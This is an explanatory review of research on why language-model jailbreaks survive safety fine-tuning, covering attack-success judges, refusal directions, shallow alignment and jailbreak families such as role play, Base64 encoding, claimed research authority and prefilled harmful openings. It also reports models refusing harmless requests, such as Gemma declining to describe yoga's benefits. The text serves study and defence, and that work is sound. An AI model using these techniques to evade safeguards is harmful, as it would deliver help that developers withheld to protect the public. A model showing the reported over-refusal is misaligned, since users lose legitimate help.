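# Why jailbreaks still work after safety fine-tuning, and why images and sound make them easier

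## Safety fine-tuning and the meaning of a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its developers train it to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have trained their models against them ever since. Jailbreaking has become harder but is still possible, and models that accept images or sound often refuse fewer of these requests than text-only models do.

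### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, they split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training runs that use billions or trillions of examples and last weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. It contains a good deal of knowledge about chemistry and programming, along with whatever harmful material the developers failed to filter out.

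A second round of training turns the base model into an assistant. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a typical sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, people write a fairly small number of ideal answers, and the model learns to predict them. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given answer. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers use an AI system instead of people for part of the feedback.

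Developers can teach refusal at each of these steps. The ideal answer to a harmful request may be a polite refusal, the people comparing answers may prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and the reward then follows their preference. Safety fine-tuning is any training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It makes the model much more likely to begin a refusal after some inputs than after others, but no line of code prevents the model from complying. Developers can also leave out safety fine-tuning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps "helpful-only" models for research, trained to be useful but not trained to be harmless.

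### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, where P asks for something the model has learned to avoid. Later work has largely kept this definition. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the same thing as a "failure of invariance": the wording changes while the harmful intent stays the same, and the output moves away from refusal. Many developers now also use separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs, so the definition should be extended to cover them. A jailbreak is therefore best understood as an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards, trained-in or external, are meant to withhold.

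An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a chat service can. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Some attackers have access between these two levels, for instance when a service also reveals the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Wei and colleagues assumed a rather weak attacker, who works through a chat window and cannot edit the developer's standing instructions or the earlier turns of the conversation.

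Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and elicits detailed, specific harmful information. They have in mind a novice attempting a long scientific process, who needs help at many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A method that works only now and then, or yields only textbook generalities, is of little use to such a person. The definition gives no figure for "vast majority", so testers have to choose one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one field of misuse,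 such as biology or hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a looser definition, under which the attack must work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Because these definitions differ, counts of universal jailbreaks from different sources may not be comparable.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. Prompt injection exploits the way a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. In its indirect form, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user. The user is usually the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST treats the two as overlapping, because a user can jailbreak a model by typing text that overrides the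 developer's instructions. For safety fine-tuning, what matters is whether the model gives its own user help that it should have withheld.

Someone who has a model's weights can eliminate its refusals with a little further training, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention". According to AISI, basic techniques do this cheaply on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The model then answers harmful requests stated plainly, without a jailbreak.

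Some misuse also requires no jailbreak, because the model never refused the request. AISI found that even within one category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests directly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to three small open-weight models. A language model graded the replies for useful content and judged that Vicuna-7B had given harmful answers to 12 of the requests and Llama 2-7B to none. Those 12 answers reveal a gap in Vicuna's training, but no attack produced them. A study that skips this baseline will credit its jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway.

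### Three hard cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get around safeguards by dividing a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. If the model puts the parts together and answers the whole request, this is clearly a jailbreak, because the parts make up the modified prompt P′. The case is harder when the user asks ten innocent-looking questions in a row and assembles the answers without the model. No single reply is on topic for the forbidden request, so anyone grading one reply at a time will find nothing wrong. Whether the series is a jailbreak depends on what the developer prohibited. For example, the written rules behind Sharma and colleagues' classifiers permit explaining high-school chemistry and prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. A user who builds a plan entirely from permitted answers has misused the model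 without jailbreaking it. If some of the parts are prohibited and got through only because each arrived alone, the series as a whole is a jailbreak.

Suppose a user asks for prohibited information as a scene in a story, and the model writes one in which a chemist mixes unnamed liquids. The model hasn't refused, but it hasn't given any useful help either. Researchers who build automatic judges disagree about how to score such answers. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that one widely used judge, JailbreakRadar, credits useful progress towards the request even when the content is indirect, incomplete or fictionalised. Other judges require specific detail. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that wraps requests in science fiction on 150 combinations of request and model. One scoring method counted 66% as successes, another 37%, and a third none.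 If a jailbreak has to produce the withheld help, the vague scene is a failed attempt, though a developer would still want to know that the model didn't refuse.

The last case is a detailed, confident answer that complies with the request but is wrong. Wei and colleagues would count it as a jailbreak, because they studied whether refusal holds and chose not to grade answers for quality or accuracy. Sharma and colleagues would not, because their attacker needs correct information. It seems better to call this a failure of refusal and treat its danger as a separate question. Strictly speaking, a wrong answer is no help and so is not a jailbreak, but the safety training did nothing here and only the model's ignorance protected the public. A more knowledgeable model with the same training would have given the right answer. AISI similarly warns that a high compliance rate in its own results does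 not show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each request and on who decides whether an answer is harmful.

Models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different reply. Most studies count a request as a success if any of up to K replies is judged harmful. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts raise this chance to about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. They also tested Llama 2 with 50 undisguised requests and got no harmful answers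 when they sent each request once. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at a common default setting for randomness, the language model that served as judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Early studies searched each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counted everything else as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied this test to an attack that translates requests into languages scarce in the training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. When a language model graded the same attack for useful content, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The rates differed because 31 of Vicuna's 50 final replies had only translated the request back into English. Mu observes that filters for toxic language are no better, because a reply can be offensive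 without answering the question, and a dangerous answer can be polite.

The grading instructions behind the 2.7% figure come from StrongREJECT, a set of test requests with an automatic judge that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A language model reads the request and the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

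score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

with both ratings first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A refusal therefore scores 0 whatever else it contains, and so does a compliant reply with the lowest rating on both scales. Take a reply that does not refuse and earns 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness. The mean of the ratings is 3, the midpoint of the original scale, and the score is 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so in their tables this reply would be a failure. Neither rating is a check of fact, and a fluent falsehood can score well.

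To validate the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and treated the median rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and HarmBench, a classifier that another group had trained for the purpose, each overestimated it by 0.01. OpenAI's moderation filter underestimated it by 0.16.

*JailMeter* (2026) argues that the leftovers of a jailbreak, such as the role play around an answer, distort StrongREJECT's scores, and proposes extracting the relevant passages before grading them. It reports 97% accuracy on its own test set. Mu ran six judges on that same set, using the same underlying language model for every judge that needed one. JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels most often, at 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second at 93.0%, ahead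 of JailMeter. On a second set, the figures were 92.3% for JADES and 89.5% for StrongREJECT. Agreement rates like these somewhat overstate how good the judges are. Only 73 of the 330 replies in JailMeter's set were real successes, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, another common judge, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of that set, yet about a third of the replies it labeled successes were actually failures.

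### Answers that comply and are useless

Souly and colleagues used their judge to evaluate 37 jailbreak methods with 313 forbidden requests on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. A few methods worked very well, especially two that use a second language model to rewrite the request. Most scored far below what their inventors had reported. For example, an earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from just translating questions into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

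"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less competent. A low score from an ordinary model could reflect unwillingness, inability, or both, so the paper used two experiments in which willingness played no part. The first sent the jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. The second applied the same 37 jailbreak methods to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming refusal in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

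Souly and colleagues measured success at overcoming refusal by searching for refusal phrases, a method they had shown to be unreliable. When a disguised request makes a model produce gibberish, this method counts the gibberish as compliance, which probably explains part of the trend.

The loss of quality does not apply to every attack, either. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined by late 2025, and the forbidden information these extracted was close in accuracy to that from a similar model with no safeguards. The two results are compatible because Souly and colleagues averaged over a broad collection of methods, many of them crude, while AISI's experts worked on each system until they had an attack that worked reliably. Attackers can also be selective. When Souly and colleagues kept only the best of their 37 methods for each request, the average score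 was at least 0.95 on all three models.

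## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model and what it leaves

The best jailbreaks get answers about as accurate as those of a model with no safeguards, so the knowledge behind those answers must have survived safety fine-tuning. A common explanation of jailbreaks is that safety fine-tuning teaches the model when to refuse without removing the harmful knowledge it gained in pretraining. An input that doesn't resemble the requests the model learned to refuse therefore gets an ordinary, helpful answer. If this is right, safety fine-tuning should change a model's weights only slightly, and researchers with access to them should be able to turn refusal off without making the model less capable. A successful jailbreak should also leave the model in much the same internal state as a harmless request.

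Researchers test these predictions by recording a model's representations. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands, for every token. This list is the token's representation at that layer. It also depends on earlier tokens, so the representation of a request's last token can carry information about the whole request. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and measure the distance and direction between two requests' points.

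### A small change in the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language so that they could control what a model knew and what it had to refuse. They reasoned that most instructions combine a task with something to perform it on, and that safety depends on both. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and a request for the history of bombs are harmless. In the artificial version, each task is a rule that swaps every symbol for another, and the text is a string of symbols that follows an invented grammar. The task and the type of string together determine whether an instruction counts as unsafe. A small model first learned the grammar and the tasks, and then learned to follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning then taught it to answer unsafe instructions with a single "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal.

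The experiment compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the null answer. Unlearning does this too, and also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, using the model's earlier probabilities as the baseline. With all three methods, what training added to a weight matrix had almost no effect on the representations of safe inputs but a large effect on those of unsafe inputs, which it pushed in directions that the original matrix hardly used. Safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning.

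Jain and colleagues then scaled the weight change ΔW by a factor α, running the model with weights W + αΔW. Setting α = 0 gives the model before safety fine-tuning, and α = 1 gives the model after. Raising α moved the clusters apart, and raising it beyond 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks while maintaining its performance on safe inputs. So the small change in the weights causes the refusals.

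To imitate jailbreaks, they mixed safe and unsafe tasks in one instruction, or expressed an unsafe task with a symbol absent from the safety data. Against one DPO-trained model, the strongest attack worked 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. The stronger the attack, the closer its representations came to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely acted on them.

Some of this resemblance is unsurprising, because the analysis covered only successful attacks, and a model that carries out an instruction can't be in the state that leads it to refuse. It is more informative that ΔW didn't respond at all, since the attacks could also have succeeded if ΔW had responded and a later layer had overridden it. The toy model is also very simple, with one symbol for every refusal and a substitution rule for every harmful ability. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared the pretrained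 and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open-weight models from Meta, but that comparison reflects all of chat training, and safety is only part of it.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the simplest possible switch. They averaged a model's representations of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is an arrow r that points from "harmless" to "harmful". They computed such arrows at many places in the model and kept the one that controlled refusal best, which they called the refusal direction. Removing it from a representation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along r:

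x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model keeps everything in x except its component along r̂.

The experiment covered 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

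Removing the refusal direction hardly changed the models' capabilities. On MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% before the removal and 79.8% after it. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, perhaps because these topics are close to those that models refuse. These results are strong evidence that models learn to refuse without losing the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak can have a similar effect without editing the model. Arditi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests, each followed by the same seemingly meaningless string. Activation along the refusal direction dropped to about the level that harmless requests produce, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one such jailbreak string, on one model.

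Results in the same paper suggest, however, that the direction controlling refusal isn't the whole mechanism. Many models come with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. After the direction was removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 79.2% without the prompt and 78.0% with it. The wording of the system prompts didn't seem to explain the difference between the two models. Llama-2 apparently had another way to refuse that the removal didn't affect.

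In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more refusal directions by training each one to have the desired effects instead of computing it from averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model comply with harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. In models with up to 14 billion weights, they found cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in positive amounts, and every direction inside it controlled refusal. Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other because later layers mix them, so the researchers also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed. They found several, which is evidence against a single refusal mechanism.

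Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, replies to questions too vague to answer, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The style of the refusal varied, with some citing a policy and others asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

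Arditi and colleagues' title is therefore right about control but oversimplifies the mechanism. One direction is usually enough to turn safety refusals on or off, even though several others would also work. Arditi and colleagues also admitted that they didn't know what their direction represents. It might be refusal, or something like "harm" or "danger".

### Recognising harm and still answering

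If the direction represents harm, a model that has lost it can no longer detect that a request is dangerous, but if it represents refusal, the model might still detect the danger and answer anyway.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to tell harmfulness and refusal apart. They collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, and compared its internal representations of them with those of other requests. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests lay near other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests lay near other harmless ones. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that the chat format adds before the answer, the requests were instead grouped by whether the model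 had accepted or refused them. The researchers also found that the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To find out what each direction does, they also asked a model whether a user's request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' own summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that "No" is itself a word of refusal, so a direction that merely promotes such words would give the same result. The researchers replied that this was close to their own view, and that the direction may elicit words of refusal more than a decision to decline. The objection doesn't affect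 the result for the harm direction, but it makes the refusal direction look more superficial.

Zhao and colleagues found that with some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed strong. This doesn't hold for all jailbreaks, and *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals.

Further training on harmless material also often weakens refusal by accident. In a larger experiment, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on such material, including general instructions and school mathematics, and obtained 138 altered versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before this training, Cao and colleagues had fitted a probe to each original model. The probe was a simple classifier that read the model's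 representations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to the altered versions of the same model.

At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 versions as it had in the original models, even in one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% for versions that still refused. Versions that kept less separation tended to show a larger rise in compliance (rank correlation −0.87). Ordinary further training evidently leaves a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact but weakens its effect on the answer.

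Deliberately harmful training may change more inside a model. Zhao and colleagues reported that it barely altered the harm signal, but *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that it turned harm-related directions by an average of 54 degrees. The training also cut the probability that a response would open with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The two findings about the harm signal are partly compatible, because the model's representations of two groups of requests can move a long way and remain just as far apart. But 54 degrees is a large turn, so the signal may not survive every attack.

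If a model can detect harm and still answer, showing it more examples of what is harmful won't be enough. Training would have to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing. A developer could also read the harm signal directly and stop the exchange whenever it is high, instead of relying on the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

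However, a readable signal does not necessarily mean that a model recognises harm. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the analysis on 15 models with reworded requests. When one model refused a request and another answered it, the signal at the end of the request was largely the same in both, while the signal just before the answer matched each model's own decision, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. But the signal at the end of the request was less reliable when requests were reworded. In every model, a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt ranked harm better than Latent Guard did. More elaborate probes only matched classifiers trained on general-purpose summaries of the text.

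The signal just before the answer did better. When Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model wrongly refused, it caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused only 32%. This advantage largely reflected the model's tendency to refuse, so the signal is a poor check on a model that has no such tendency.

Differences in vocabulary can inflate a probe's score. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, followed one open model through 39 stages of training and scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The scores were above 0.9 even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. When the test requests were reworded, the scores from early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and later scores rose unevenly as training went on. Cao and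 colleagues, who took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, found the same pattern with requests of matched length and from new sources, though the probe was weaker on new sources to begin with. They also point out that a probe shows what a representation contains, which may not be what the model uses. Their result rules out lost information as the reason refusal weakened, but it doesn't establish that the model understood the request as harmful in the way a person would.

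### Refusal in the first few tokens

The experiments described so far examine the model's state before it answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the answer itself in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and argued that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the answer's first few tokens. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

Qi and colleagues first gave 330 harmful instructions to base models. Llama-2 7B produced harmful text for 68.6% of them, and Gemma 7B for 85.4%. When they supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the models continue, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words. In ordinary text, people who begin by saying they can't do something rarely go on to do it, and the models had learned this in pretraining. Safety fine-tuning can therefore produce safe behaviour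 just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely. The chat version of Llama-2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written in advance and compared the predictions of the chat and base versions at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v and q(v) the probability that the base model gives to it, the divergence is

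D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum taken over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose the only possible openings are "Sorry" and "Sure", and the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99% where the base model gives it 30%. The divergence is then about 1.14. If at a later point the models give some word 60% and 55%, it is only about 0.005. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

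The comparison includes the effects of all chat training, as it did for Jain and colleagues, so the curve alone doesn't prove much about safety. Qi and colleagues strengthened the case with a second experiment, in which they started the chat models' responses with the opening of a harmful answer and gradually lengthened it. The share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Once past the opening, the models often continued much as a base model would.

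Partway through a harmful answer, the model's representations still indicate that something is wrong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the representations at those markers. These representations clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer. It was much weaker in the representations at the answer's ordinary words. Zhao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues likewise found that harm remained detectable inside models that went on to comply.

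Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to what is missing from the training data. People writing ideal answers for supervised fine-tuning would find it unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer for the training to penalise.

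Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, look for the cause in the arithmetic of training. The quantity that training minimises is a sum with one term for each token of the answer:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of this sum. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens dominate the gradient for two reasons. An early token depends on little earlier text, so its training signal stays strong, while a later token's signal weakens as it passes through a long context. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so they affect many terms of the sum, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. Safety fine-tuning therefore greatly changes how a model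 starts an answer but leaves the later parts incompletely trained.

Their main evidence comes from running an aligned Llama model next to its base version and, at each step, penalising the tokens that the base version preferred more strongly than the aligned model did. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the attack worked 47.5% of the time without the penalty and 0.2% with it. Scores on most tests of general ability changed by no more than a point or two. So pushing the later part of an answer away from the base model restores refusal.

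That supports the claim that safety fine-tuning is shallow more than it supports the proposed explanation of why. The tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the fine-tuned model did were mostly punctuation and formatting, and it is unclear how favoring these could lead to a harmful answer. There will always be some such tokens when two models differ, because each model's probabilities must add up to 1. One of the analyses also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so part of the difference may come from the separate releases rather than from safety fine-tuning.

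A simpler explanation, based on the gradient of the loss, would predict much the same pattern. The gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. This is −0.95 at p = 0.05, but only −0.05 at p = 0.95. A base model rarely opens its answer with a refusal, so the gradient for the opening words is large. Once the opening is in place, the model is already likely to complete the refusal, as Qi and colleagues' experiment with base models showed, so the gradient for the later words is small.

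The two explanations also have different implications for training on other data. If training has little effect on later tokens because of how the loss is built, new data should make little difference. But Qi and colleagues made refusals deeper by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Missing examples therefore seem to explain more of the shallowness than the loss does. It looks like a product of the usual training recipe, which developers can change.

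### From open models to the leading ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open-weight models. Qi and colleagues analysed models with about 7 billion weights, and Cao and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Arditi and colleagues reached 72 billion, but warned that their result might not hold for larger models or the leading commercial ones. Outside researchers can't check this on the commercial models because their makers don't release the weights.

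There is some reason to expect the broad pattern to hold, because it appears in models from several developers, across a wide range of sizes and different training methods. The jailbreaks that testers have found in commercial systems also show that those systems retain harmful knowledge, but not whether they have a refusal direction or how many tokens deep their refusals go.

The evidence is thinnest for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Cao and colleagues switched this feature off in Qwen3 models that have it, as did Mishra and colleagues. With the feature on, a model's first tokens are the start of its reasoning, and it may reconsider the request many times before it replies. An account of refusal based on the opening words of an answer could be wrong for such models, or it could apply to the opening of the reasoning instead.

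## Two ways safety training fails, and the jailbreak families that use them

Safety fine-tuning leaves harmful knowledge in place and mainly affects how an answer begins, so a jailbreak only has to keep the refusal from starting. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for how a prompt can do this, and many later studies have adopted them. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The model may comply if refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text at an unnatural point. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does, so a model can learn to read a code or a rare language without learning to refuse requests written in it.

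Developers can, at least in principle, fill a gap in the training data, but more examples of refusal won't remove a conflict between two things they want the model to do.

### The 2023 study

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They first used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, some of them adapted, so training could have taught the models to refuse them. They tried 30 methods, including several controls, and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They then tried the three strongest methods on another 317 requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude refused without a jailbreak.

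GPT-4 answered one of the 32 undisguised requests, and Claude answered none. The best method against GPT-4 worked on 94% of the requests, and the best against Claude worked on 84%. Both methods combined simple techniques, most of which worked on fewer than half of the requests alone. On each model, at least one method succeeded for every request. On the larger set, the three strongest methods together succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% to Claude.

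Some of the controls tested the idea of competing objectives. Giving GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight of the 32 requests, while the same rules in reverse worked on none, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence from agreeable openings is weaker. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase worked on seven requests, compared with two for a neutral greeting, and the agreeable phrase never worked on Claude.

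Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would solve neither problem. OpenAI's method of training with human feedback rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour. A larger model trained with the same objective faces the same trade-off and can still favour a natural continuation over a refusal. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with size. When the researchers wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers only 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers 34% of the time. A filter that can't read Base64 can't block a request written in it, so the paper calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model.

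GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in their safety training as well as their size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of scale alone. One popular role-play prompt showed the opposite pattern, working on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of those to GPT-4. The argument can hold even if larger models aren't more vulnerable overall, because it depends only on new abilities creating new ways to make a request and on refusal not automatically extending to them.

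### Role play and claimed authority

A role-play jailbreak surrounds the request with a character, a scene or a set of rules that makes refusal seem out of place. The prompt that worked so well on the GPT models never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. That training also made Claude refuse a harmless request in the same role play, and it did not protect Claude against other jailbreak methods.

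An attacker can instead claim a professional reason for asking. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an AI attacker held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude complied fully in two and Gemini in one, each time in reply to the first message. The attacker presented the request that worked on both models as graduate research, and the other successful request as a stress test of a network. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate a rate, and the attacker refused to write three of its ten possible messages to Gemini. Still, the simplest form of the technique sometimes worked on leading models in early 2026. Developers can't just train a model to reject such claims, because many are true.

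*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines what this kind of framing changes inside a model. It tested four open-weight models, with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, on 920 harmful requests, both plain and placed in four role-play settings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a security exercise and a historical case study. Across the models, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for the plain requests and, averaged over the settings, from 0% to 10.4% with role play. For three of the models, the role-play prompts also lacked the short system prompt that came with the plain requests, which may explain part of the drop. Gemma, the fourth model, had no system prompt in either case, and its refusals also fell.

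For each harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then took the difference between the two groups' average representations, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference for the same requests in role play. The score

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

shows how much of the original difference remains. It is 1 if role play leaves the difference along r at full strength, and 0 if nothing remains along r. If r = (2, 0) and δ = (0.5, 1), for example, the score is 1/4.

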